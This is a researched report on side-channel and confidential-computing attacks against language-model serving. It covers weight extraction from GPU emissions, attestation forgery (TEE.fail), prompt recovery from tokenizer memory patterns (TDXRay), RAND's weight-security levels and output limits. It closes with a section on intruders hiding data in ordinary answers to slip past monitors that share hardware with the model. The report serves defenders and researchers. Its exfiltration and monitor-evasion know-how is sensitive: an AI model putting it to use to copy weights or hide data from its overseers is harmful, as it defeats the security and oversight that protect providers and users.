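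Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated how many tokens a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested only 20 prompts, one at a time. Their estimate relied on a pattern that appeared when the program shut down after answering. A commercial server keeps its model loaded and works on many requests at once, so this pattern wouldn't mark the end of each answer.

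Partitioning a GPU also doesn't hide its total power draw, which Fu and colleagues used for the age estimates described earlier. Their average error fell to 7.8 years in a more controlled version of that experiment, where a separate program on the machine recorded the power.

None of the attacks across partitions recovered the wording of a prompt or any weights. The shared counters in the GH200 can also serve as a covert channel at about 8,500 bits a second, but sending one terabyte at that speed would take roughly 30 years. More importantly, a partition is a fraction of one GPU. A frontier model that fills many whole GPUs doesn't share them this way, so these leaks mainly concern companies that run small models on rented partitions.

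### Recovering weights

A weight leaks because the chip multiplies it by many different inputs. For each possible value of the weight, an analyst can predict how the emissions should vary from input to input. The value whose prediction best matches the measured emissions is probably correct. The analyst must know the inputs and the architecture, and the attack becomes much harder when the chip combines several unknown weights before it stores a result.

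Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) believed *BarraCUDA* was the first work to recover weights from a GPU by physical measurement. They placed a probe close to the chip on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the work in *Kraken* to Tensor Cores, the GPU units that do most of the arithmetic in large models, and tried measuring from farther away.

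| Study and device | Model | Position of probe or antenna | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network | At the chip | 9,564 parameters from the first two layers |
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNet-B0 | At the chip | 316 weights from the first layer |
| *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano | A two-layer image network | At the chip | All 288 weights of the first layer |
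| *Kraken*, RTX 4090 | Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters | 1 metre away, behind glass | The correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th for three separate weights |

EfficientNet-B0 has several million parameters, so even the largest extraction recovered well under 1 per cent of the model. On the Jetson Nano, recording the emissions took ten days and aligning the recordings took up to two more. The analysis then took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, analysing a model with a billion weights would take one machine about 11,400 years. The work can easily be divided among machines, and better methods would shorten it. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting all of EfficientNet-B0 was beyond their computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

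*Kraken* modelled the calculations that a GPU carries out in parallel, and needed an average of 100,000 close-range recordings per weight, compared with about 300,000 for the 8-bit weights in *BarraCUDA*. But the researchers had to choose inputs that were mostly zero, so that only one unknown weight affected each result. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because users choose only the tokens, and the embedding table fixes the numbers that each token becomes.

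*Kraken* measured radio emissions from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, from a metre away. The number of tokens generated was clearly visible in the signal, but the evidence for recovering weights was much weaker. The test assumed that seven neighbouring weights were already known, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in only one of three cases. Without the neighbouring weights, there could be up to 2^44 possibilities, more than three billion times as many. *Kraken* describes the attack as not yet practical.

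An attacker may need to extract fewer weights if a company has customised a public model using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. The attacker has no such advantage against a frontier model whose weights are all secret. *Kraken* presents LoRA weights as its intended target, but its experiments did not extract any.

### From a circuit board to a data centre

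The Jetson Nano's GPU has one streaming multiprocessor, the block in which a GPU does its arithmetic. The Orin Nano has eight and an H100 has 132. *BarraCUDA* suggests that an attacker could scan each multiprocessor of a large GPU and use several probes at once, at greater expense, but doesn't test this. A large model may also be spread over many such GPUs, and the attacker would then have to measure every GPU that holds a different part of the weights.

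When a model is divided among GPUs, the traffic on the links between them is another signal, which *NVBleed* (2025) examined. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, an attacker can learn how GPUs communicate by competing for a link, but only if the attacker can saturate it, which is increasingly difficult on modern links. This could help to show how a provider has divided a model, but it wouldn't reveal the weights.

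Researchers have only partly tested how batching affects these attacks. On the Orin Nano, processing 16 images at a time instead of one raised the number of recordings needed from about 300,000 to 500,000 per weight. The increase was small partly because the board did much of the extra work in sequence. A data-centre GPU does far more in parallel. *Kraken* still detected a weight-dependent signal from the RTX 4090 with batches of 32 and 128, but every request in the batch contained the same text. On a commercial server, most of the text comes from other users and changes constantly, so the attacker wouldn't know most of the inputs. That should make the analysis much harder, but neither study measured how much.

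Reduced precision, which providers use to save memory and time, makes weights easier to recover in some ways and harder in others. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, whereas *BarraCUDA* had to consider 35,330 for a 16-bit one. But the hardware processes 8-bit weights in groups. In the deeper layers of EfficientNet-B0, four unknown weights contributed to each stored result, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations, so the researchers got no further than the first layer on the Orin Nano. Reduced precision can also reveal a little about the weights before any measurement. The usual conversion scales each block of weights to its largest value, so at least one weight in the block must be at the end of the range.

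The effects of distance and shielding are mostly untested. *Kraken* showed that a signal from a single graphics card in a laboratory can pass through air and a pane of glass, but a data centre surrounds each GPU with metal, cooling equipment and other machines that emit similar signals. The researchers expect metal shielding to prevent attacks from a distance, although they didn't test it. Getting close to the chip would require removing the cooling equipment, which they warn could make the GPU overheat and shut down.

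These obstacles are strong but indirect evidence that radio emissions were not a practical way to copy frontier weights in 2026. The tested attacks recovered few weights even with a known architecture, a cooperative machine and days of recording. However, nobody published a measurement of a large model in a working data centre, so the size of the safety margin is a matter of judgement. Anyone able to work undisturbed inside a server for days would also have other options, such as attacking the memory bus, which carries much more data.

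### Reducing the leaks

Hardware leaks have no single remedy, and few of the studies measured what a defence would cost.

| Defence | Leak | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off simultaneous multithreading | Cache activity when software writes out tokens | 25–35% of performance |
| Rearrange the token table or restart the program | The same | Slower responses after restarts; the observer can learn the new pattern |
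| Withhold power and temperature readings | Model identity and some user data | Customers lose information about the hardware they rent |
| Give each partition its own counters and driver | Activity in neighbouring partitions | New hardware; no separate drivers for the GH200 |
| Give each customer a whole GPU | The same | Unused capacity |
| Metal shielding | Radio emissions at a distance | Little protection if somebody can open the machine |
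| Shuffle or mask the calculations | Weights and other secret numbers | Slower inference |

Restarting the program helps little against a fast observer. Weiss and colleagues needed about six minutes to learn the patterns of a newly started model when they could send it unusual prompts, and about three hours with ordinary conversation.

Withholding power readings is probably the easiest of these measures. Linux already restricted access to similar readings from ordinary processors after researchers used them to recover encryption keys. In response to *Energon*, NVIDIA said that operators should disable the readings for partitioned GPUs and confidential computing. In October 2026, Fu and colleagues could still read the power draw from a single small partition without administrator rights, so operators can't assume that partitioning a GPU hides its power draw.

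NVIDIA did not regard the GH200 leak as a security issue. It called the information coarse and said that untrusted customers don't share its NVLink connections. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack needs only the counters and driver, not a shared connection. "Coarse" is a fair description of what their demonstrated attacks revealed, which was the model and the approximate length of its work. But the researchers expect the same counters could reveal how often another customer uses a particular region of memory, to within 5 per cent.

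Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so that the attacker doesn't know which weight a signal belongs to. Masking mixes random numbers into the calculation to hide the real values. Both are established in cryptography, but a language model would need them throughout billions of multiplications per token, and neither *BarraCUDA* nor *Kraken* measured how much they would slow it down. For a provider with guarded buildings, controlling who can reach the machines is likely to be much cheaper. A company that sells a model inside a camera or a drone can't control access this way, because the buyer can open the device and measure it for as long as they like.

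## Confidential computing and the attacks on it

A server's administrators can normally copy anything in its memory, and physical security doesn't stop them. Chip makers designed trusted execution environments to prevent this, and by late 2026 several large AI companies were running or testing inference inside them.

### What the hardware promises

Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a program has to decrypt data before it can work on it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes confidential computing as a way to protect data while a program is using it. Newer systems such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that may share its hardware with others. The processor keeps the virtual machine's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip. The operator's management software,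 known as the hypervisor or host, still controls when the virtual machine runs and which memory it gets, but cannot read the contents of that memory.

A remote customer can't see whether a server has this protection switched on, so the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running in the environment, along with details such as the firmware version. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how the customer's software can use this statement. The software checks the signature, compares the fingerprint of the running code with that of the provider's public source code, and only then sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the attested code can read it. Public logs keep old statements so that an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

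A large model also needs a GPU. A program in the confidential virtual machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model on the GPU, so a protected processor with an ordinary GPU would leave the weights and the KV cache exposed. NVIDIA's H100 can extend the protection to its own memory and computation, and it produces its own attestation. The customer relies on the processor's attestation to verify the code in the virtual machine, and on that code to send data to the GPU only if the GPU's attestation is valid. If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, a valid GPU attestation doesn't show that the customer's prompt is going to that GPU.

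Even when the chain is intact, the host can observe a good deal. It forwards the encrypted packets, so it sees their sizes and timing, as a network eavesdropper does. It also schedules the work, allocates memory and shares the processor's caches with the virtual machine. If the code inside the virtual machine shares a prefix cache between customers, one customer can use timing to detect hits on another's cached prefixes, because a cache hit still shortens prefill when memory is encrypted.

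### TEE.fail: forging the attestation

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue, showed that somebody with physical access to a server could forge the first link by observing the encrypted data travelling between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of this at around $170,000, but the team did it for under $1,000, with second-hand parts and skills that a hobbyist might have.

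They didn't break the encryption itself. The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. If the chip stores a value m at address a under key k, the memory receives

$$c = E_k(a, m),$$

and the same three inputs always give the same c. Suppose a program keeps the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address. An observer who watches that address sees one of two ciphertexts and can tell whenever the answer changes. Once the observer learns which ciphertext means yes, perhaps because they supplied that answer themselves, they can recognise it from then on without ever knowing the key.

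Intel accepted this weakness so that it could encrypt more memory. Its earlier design for personal computers did not have the weakness but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, whereas the server version supports a terabyte. Adding a fresh random value to every write would hide the repetitions, but the chip would have to store and later fetch each value.

Chuang and colleagues used the repetitions to recover an attestation key. When Intel's software signs a statement, it looks up values in a small table in an order that depends on a secret. The researchers worked out the order by recognising the ciphertexts of the table's entries, and they needed only one signature to recover the key. The processor was in the state that Intel's system rates as fully trusted and up to date, so a customer who checked its status would have found nothing wrong.

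With that key, the researchers could sign a statement that any computer was a protected Intel machine. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation without attacking the GPU while running two unprotected applications, a notebook for writing code and a front end for a language model. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not hide ciphertext from an observer on the wires.

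In its notice *TEE.fail*, published on 28 October 2025, Intel lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Intel says the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD takes the same position, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel also indicated that a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor after sale, can't change the memory encryption on current chips.

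The position is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings, the setting these products were designed for. But it doesn't help customers who use confidential computing because they distrust the operator, since the operator can open the machine. Attestation identifies the chip and the code, but not who has physical access to the chip. A dishonest operator could in principle take the attestation key from one processor and use it to forge attestations for a whole building of unprotected ones.

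Confidential computing works best when different companies run the software and guard the hardware. If an AI start-up rents machines from a large cloud provider, the start-up's customers have to trust the cloud provider's physical security team but not the start-up's staff. If the company that serves the model also owns the building, customers have to trust that company, though perhaps only its physical security team and not every administrator.

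After the disclosure, some blockchain projects that let anybody with the right hardware join began to check where each processor is. One method verifies that the machine is in a known cloud. A stricter method accepts only individual processors that somebody has confirmed are in secure places. Either would make a key taken from a processor in a private home useless, as long as whoever confirms the locations is honest and careful.

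### TDXRay: watching without touching the hardware

An operator can learn what a customer typed without opening the machine. *TDXRay*, a paper by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined what a malicious host can observe of a virtual machine under Intel's TDX. Intel had already blocked some methods that worked on older systems, such as direct access to the tables that map memory.

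The host still has two ways to learn which memory a virtual machine is using. Because it manages memory, it can find out which page, a block of 4,096 bytes, is in use. Because it also shares the processor's caches with the virtual machine, it can narrow the location down to 64 bytes. Neither method reveals what is stored there, but if the host knows what kind of data belongs at each location, the order in which a program accesses them can be as informative as the data.

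A tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens, is a program of this kind. It looks up pieces of the text in a table of the model's vocabulary, and each entry has a fixed place in memory while the program runs. A host that sees which entries the tokenizer visits can work out the pieces. The spy programs described earlier exploited similar tables, but they ran beside an unprotected model, whereas here the encryption was on and working. Since tokenization normally happens on the CPU, moving the model's arithmetic to a protected GPU wouldn't stop the leak. The host needs only the vocabulary, not the weights, and companies that adapt a public model usually leave its vocabulary unchanged.

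Hornetz and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from a public dataset, each of which the virtual machine processed once. They scored each recovered text P′ against the original P by

$$1 - \frac{d(P, P')}{\max(|P|, |P'|)},$$

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A 60-character question with five wrong letters scores about 92 per cent.

| Result | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters |
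|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions less than half recovered | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Complete card details recovered from invented profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered from the same profiles | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The last two rows come from a second test, which used made-up personal profiles as prompts. An attack succeeded only if it recovered the exact number, so these results are stronger than most of the reconstructions described so far, where a text counted as recovered if its meaning was roughly right. The second test also used one observation per prompt, whereas cache-timing attacks need many guesses for each token.

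The test conditions still favoured the attacker. The virtual machine had a single processor core, ran llama.cpp and handled one prompt at a time. The host first had to learn where the vocabulary was in memory, which took about six hours for Llama and has to be repeated whenever the program restarts. The accuracy figures assume that this step succeeded. For the 500 questions, another language model then separated the original prompt from the leftovers of the lookup process. A commercial server that tokenises many users' prompts at once would produce a messier record, and the researchers didn't test one. However, a cloud operator has plenty of time to prepare and controls the schedule, so it could perhaps arrange conditions with less noise.

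Neither Intel nor AMD promises to protect against leaks of this sort. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel's threat model for TDX explicitly excludes side channels through caches and similar shared hardware, and AMD's excludes attacks in which the hypervisor watches which pages a virtual machine uses. Both companies expect software developers to deal with the problem. Most developers have no practical way to find out whether their programs leak, which is one reason the researchers built their tool.

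A data-oblivious table can protect tokenisation by making the memory access patterns of all lookups indistinguishable. In the researchers' benchmark, this made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds, far less than the model needs to answer a short prompt. Very long prompts may need a more efficient design. Placing the vocabulary at random, secret locations in memory would add less overhead and would stop the attack as published, though perhaps not a variant that works without a complete map of those locations.

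This kind of repair protects only one step. Any other part of the serving software whose memory use depends on the text could leak in a similar way, and someone has to find and rewrite each one. Changes to the processor would give more general protection. Intel could let a virtual machine forbid the host from altering its memory layout while it runs, since many customers don't need the host to do this. It could also stop the host from learning the state of the virtual machine's cache entries. Software can watch for the unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses that the attack causes, but this would detect the attack only after some text had leaked.

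### What the attacks mean for weights

RAND, an American research organisation, recommends confidential computing to protect the weights of frontier models. The model's owner encrypts the stored weights and releases the key only to a machine that presents a valid attestation. Someone who copies the file from a disk or logs in as an administrator gets nothing usable.

TEE.fail threatens this arrangement much more directly than it threatens any single prompt. If the owner's key server accepts a forged statement, it sends the key to an unprotected machine, and whoever runs that machine can copy all the weights at once, without having to reconstruct anything from faint signals as the researchers who measured radio emissions did. Chuang and colleagues didn't try this with a model, but they showed a similar kind of failure on a blockchain network called Secret, where they extracted one machine's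 private key and with it the master key that the whole network shares.

The defence is also easier for weights than for prompts. A laboratory can list the processors it owns or rents, refuse all others, and require that they be kept in guarded buildings. A member of the public using a chat page can do none of this. The remaining danger comes from insiders with physical access to a listed machine.

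TDXRay recovered text but no weights. A dense model reads all its weights for every token, so the order of its reads mostly reflects its architecture. Deterministic encryption could also leak information about the weights, because intermediate results depend on them and a repeated result at the same address produces the same ciphertext. Neither team set out to measure how much this reveals.

### Private inference in late 2026

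Companies call inference inside a trusted execution environment "private inference". Apple, Google and Meta had versions in production by December 2025, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Hornetz and colleagues give the example of Meta using it for AI features in WhatsApp. Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines with protected H100s. Forough and colleagues cite an industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 per cent said their organisation used confidential computing in production and 57 per cent said theirs was piloting or testing it. Those figures cover every kind of workload, so they are weak evidence of how widely it is used for language models.

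The frontier laboratories took up confidential computing later. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a white paper on it, and on 25 November 2026 OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted outside attested hardware, that OpenAI was still adding capacity, and that it had set no date for a general release. The feature was in alpha and had no published price, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a companion system that looks for abuse without showing the content to staff.

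Services that run on Intel's or AMD's processors are exposed to attacks outside the chip makers' security guarantees unless they add protection of their own. The TDXRay team told Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about its results in November 2025, so all six had a year's notice by the time of OpenAI's test. An outsider would need to see a company's code to know whether it has fixed its tokeniser. OpenPCC, an open standard described by the Cloud Security Alliance, specifies more protection than most. It aims to keep customers anonymous and to prevent leaks through response timing, payments and other records about a request.

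Smaller providers were already selling private inference as their main attraction, and two of them had serious incidents in November 2026. According to Miller, the intruder did not need a side channel in either case.

Phala provides only private inference, yet it was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped after Moore's test with planted secrets. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard that the protection would not have covered anyway. Phala had been handling 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for OpenRouter, but handled none after 11 November.

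NEAR AI had the protection turned on, and attestation proved that it was running the code it said it was running. But that code had a flaw, which an attacker used between 6 and 8 November to run malicious code inside the environment. A company called teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR's software since July. In August it noted that some of the control functions needed no password, but it missed the two further mistakes that made this exploitable.

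A third problem turned up at Venice, which resells private inference with what it calls end-to-end encryption. The key that the protected machine uses to encrypt its answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, where Venice's server can replace it. An insider or an intruder could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this. The only professional audit Miller knows of, in 2025, covered a component that all three companies' systems use.

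Public code and signed statements let anybody check a provider's promises, but somebody competent has to do the checking. Each update changes the code's fingerprint, so customers must either review the new version or trust somebody who has. Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties in the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, along with handling incidents and deciding where the trusted boundary lies.

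### What it costs

Cryptographic techniques can compute on encrypted data without trusted hardware, but they slow the work down by a factor of 100 to 10,000, according to Forough and colleagues. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. Confidential computing instead lets the processor work on decrypted data inside the chip, so the arithmetic needn't slow down much, and the extra work should fall mostly on data entering or leaving the chip.

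The overhead is less clear for a frontier model spread over many GPUs. Forough and colleagues list GPU performance at the scale of large language models as one of six open problems. The overhead also depends on which leaks a provider closes. A data-oblivious tokeniser adds little, but padding replies, separating customers' caches and sending tokens at a constant rate all add as much overhead inside a trusted execution environment as outside one.

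### Which attackers it stops

| Attacker | Can they read prompts or weights directly? | What they may still learn or do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, or intruder with full control of the host's software | No, if the protection is on | Recover prompts from patterns of memory use |
| Another customer on the same server | No | Time shared caches and queues |
| Eavesdropper on the network | No, but ordinary encryption already prevents this | Infer topics from packet sizes and timing |
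| Intruder who exploits a flaw in the attested code | Yes | Whatever that code can do |
| Someone with physical access to a processor | Possibly, by forging attestation | Vouch for unprotected machines |

The first row accounts for most of the value. A rogue employee who browses conversations, or an intruder who copies every prompt passing through a host, is a more common danger than a cloud operator who reconstructs text from memory patterns. Moore's planted secrets showed that such copying was happening in 2026. A provider that keeps the protection switched on and the attested code small enough to review makes those thefts much harder. A customer whose adversary is the cloud operator itself, or a government that can compel it, should trust the hardware less. Running a model on their own machines may be safer for that customer, even if the model is weaker.

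## Expert assessments of the risk to frontier weights

No published attack has copied a frontier model's weights through a side channel, and outsiders can't test whether one would work. Estimates of the risk therefore depend on the judgement of people who know how AI laboratories, data centres and spies work.

RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. The study lists side channels among 38 ways to steal weights, which range from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them the tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate them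 in person.

The final scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, not an average, and RAND overruled opinions that contradicted documented attacks. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so the score for an unusual method may reflect the views of only a few people.

Each score estimates the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights. Side channels could therefore score highly because an attacker might pick up a useful password, even if nobody could read a terabyte of weights from a GPU's radio emissions.

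Side channels were among the methods the experts disagreed about most. The experts also disagreed more about states than about amateurs and criminals. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1. The first defences aimed at emissions appear at level 4, which is meant to stop most state operations. This suggests that the experts saw little danger from weaker attackers, although RAND also weighed other considerations. They may have been too optimistic, because RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. An opportunistic professional could afford that equipment, but would still need the skill to use it and a way to get close.

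Secrecy makes such judgements hard to check. Governments knew about leaks through radio emissions around the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on them appeared in 1985. *Side Channels*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's security textbook, mentions brief earlier references in RAND reports of 1967 and 1970. RAND argues that its scores may be too low because most advanced state operations never become public. The history supports this, but the same argument would justify almost any score, so the experts' reasons deserve more weight than their numbers.

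### Why keys worry experts more than weights

Many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the weights are large and the channels are slow. RAND is more concerned that a side channel could leak a key that decrypts the weights or a credential that grants access to them. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, while a terabyte of weights is about 31 billion times as large.

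Sella Nevo, who led the study, explains how power draw can give away a key in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). RSA, a widely used encryption method, raises a number to a secret power. A simple program works through the binary digits of that power. At each digit after the first it squares the running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by the original number. For a secret power of 13, which is 1101 in binary, the steps are

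$$x \xrightarrow{\text{square}} x^2 \xrightarrow{\text{multiply}} x^3 \xrightarrow{\text{square}} x^6 \xrightarrow{\text{square}} x^{12} \xrightarrow{\text{multiply}} x^{13}.$$

Squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of power, so an observer who can tell them apart can read off the digits. Nevo also mentions malware that uses a phone's microphone to work out a password from the sound of someone typing it on a nearby computer.

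Later experiments fit this ranking. *BarraCUDA* recovered only a small part of one image network, while TEE.fail recovered an attestation key, which an attacker might use to obtain the key that decrypts a model's weights.

The attacker would still need the encrypted file, and would have to move about a terabyte out of the building or over the network without anyone noticing. This is one reason RAND asks for independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It recommends two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

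Experts agreed much more readily about insiders. Nevo asks what happens if 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

At level 3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights, which on the same assumptions lowers the chance from 98 to 33 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is only illustrative, but it shows why a laboratory might restrict access before spending money on shielding.

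### The five security levels

Each level describes the protection that a company would need against one class of attacker. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Measures relevant to side channels or bulk copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None specific |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers; keys in a management system |
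| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most state operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; basic emission protection |
| 5 | States' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Noise and delays on outside connections; constant inference time |

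Basic emission protection at level 4 mostly means physical distance. The machines that hold the weights can't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall with strangers on the other side. Staff must leave phones and laptops outside. A cloud provider that doesn't give the company at least a separate room would not meet this requirement.

Experts overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, though RAND described it in 2024 as not yet ready for production. RAND also required the trusted execution environment to withstand physical attacks. Confidential computing on GPUs did not meet that requirement in 2024, and TEE.fail later showed that the processors used to attest those GPUs didn't either. Turning on confidential computing is therefore not enough to meet this part of level 4.

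At level 5, connections to the outside add noise and delays, and the time a computation takes must not depend on the values of the weights. Ordinary matrix multiplication already nearly meets the second requirement, but speculative decoding and mixture-of-experts routing do not. In speculative decoding, the weights help determine how many proposed tokens the model accepts. A strict constant-time requirement would rule out both techniques or make every request take as long as the slowest case. It would still not protect prompts if, for instance, customers shared a prefix cache.

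Level 5 also requires either a completely isolated network or a new kind of hardware for running the model. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. RAND proposes a version that would hold a whole model, answer requests and have no function for exporting the weights. As of 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

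### How much could leave through a narrow channel

In one of RAND's examples, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. The table illustrates the size argument by showing how long various secrets would take to leave the server at that rate. It assumes a one-terabyte model, with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each.

| Secret | Approximate size | Time at 400 kilobytes an hour |
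|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a second |
| Architecture | 300 bytes | 3 seconds |
| Training program of 30,000 lines | 1.2 megabytes | 3 hours |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits each | 62.5 gigabytes | 18 years |
| All the weights at 4 bits each | 250 gigabytes | 71 years |
| All the weights at 16 bits each | 1 terabyte | 285 years |

The two rows for 4-bit weights matter because a thief may not need an exact copy. Models still work fairly well at 4 bits per weight, and part of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size of their weights is at most a tenth of the file size.

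Nevo warns against treating today's attacks as the limit. Researchers once needed at least 50,000 queries to extract the secret key from some mobile phone cards, and manufacturers responded by blocking cards after too many queries. A few years later, eight queries were enough. This is a good reason to expect better attacks on keys, but a weaker reason to expect them on weights, because a phone key is tiny and no method can extract 250 gigabytes from eight short answers. Someone who only wants to imitate a model's behaviour can avoid this limit by training another model on its answers, but that isn't a side-channel attack.

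### The dispute over output limits

Limiting the output rate is an obvious defence to consider if the weights can leave only slowly. RAND reports a "heated debate" about it. Some experts called it extremely useful and thought legitimate users would hardly notice. Others said it wouldn't work and would severely harm ordinary use.

At level 4, RAND suggests limiting all data leaving the protected machines each year to, for example, 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At four bytes of text per token, the machines could send out about 400 tokens a second in total. This may be plenty for a research cluster, but a service that writes a trillion tokens a month sends out about four terabytes of text, equal in size to four copies of the model and far over the limit.

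The provider could divide its machines into many small groups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. But an attacker who controlled several groups could take a different part of the model from each. Even a single group's limit would allow 62.5 gigabytes, the quarter of the model listed in the table, to leave in 15 months. RAND says more research is needed to choose the right threshold.

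Quotas for staff have a similar weakness. RAND suggests one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and, as an example, a maximum of 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 20 years to take the 4-bit weights, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. The quotas therefore work only if somebody monitors the total across all accounts.

The sceptics of a simple cap on outgoing traffic seem right about popular public services, and its supporters seem right about research machines, which need to send out much less. A provider can allow more traffic if its monitoring can check that the outgoing text is the model's answer.

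### Design secrets are small enough to overhear

A slow channel does not protect the ideas behind a model as it protects the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these ideas, which include architectures, training methods and ways to run models more cheaply. It draws on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and lists 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of them from the earlier framework. The six new ones include looking over somebody's shoulder, drawing out information in conversation and learning from former employees.

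Some of the most valuable ideas take few words to explain. Workshop participants said that the transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers and engineers to use it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times, as LeakyLMs has done for Llama models. Only ideas that affect the running model leak this way. A new method of cleaning training data, for example, might not affect response times.

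The experts considered people the greatest danger, especially employees who say too much at conferences or among friends. They disagreed about physical defences. At level 4, the framework adds radio shielding, soundproof rooms and noise to mask side channels. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen. Shielding a laboratory also doesn't prevent paying customers from measuring response times.

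### What had changed by late 2026

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Two years later, there was little public sign of a breakthrough. Confidential computing had moved from trials into commercial use, which removed one obstacle to level 4, but it remained vulnerable to physical attacks. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still calling for guidelines on protecting weights from theft and for a prototype in a government facility. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expected that the top two levels of protection for insights might need government support, and that secure buildings and vetted staff could take years to arrange. Their workshop took place five months before the TEE.fail disclosure, so its ratings can't reflect that attack.

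Outsiders can't easily tell which level a laboratory has reached. In 2024 RAND found that the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI tied security to a model's risk but had not yet set out concrete measures. Both companies have since published white papers on confidential computing, which is only one of the measures at level 4. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which include almost no protections against side channels. RAND also intended its levels as benchmarks, not as a standard with inspections, so a company that announced it had reached level 4 would still have to explain how it limits output, where its machines are and who has physical access to them.

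## Monitoring pipelines

A busy public service sends out too much text for a traffic limit alone to protect its weights, so the provider also has to check what it sends. Side channels and covert channels complicate that check. An intruder who controls the server can hide data in answers that look ordinary. A monitor that runs on the same machines as the model also shares caches, queues and arithmetic with it, so the two aren't isolated from each other.

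### Data hidden in ordinary answers

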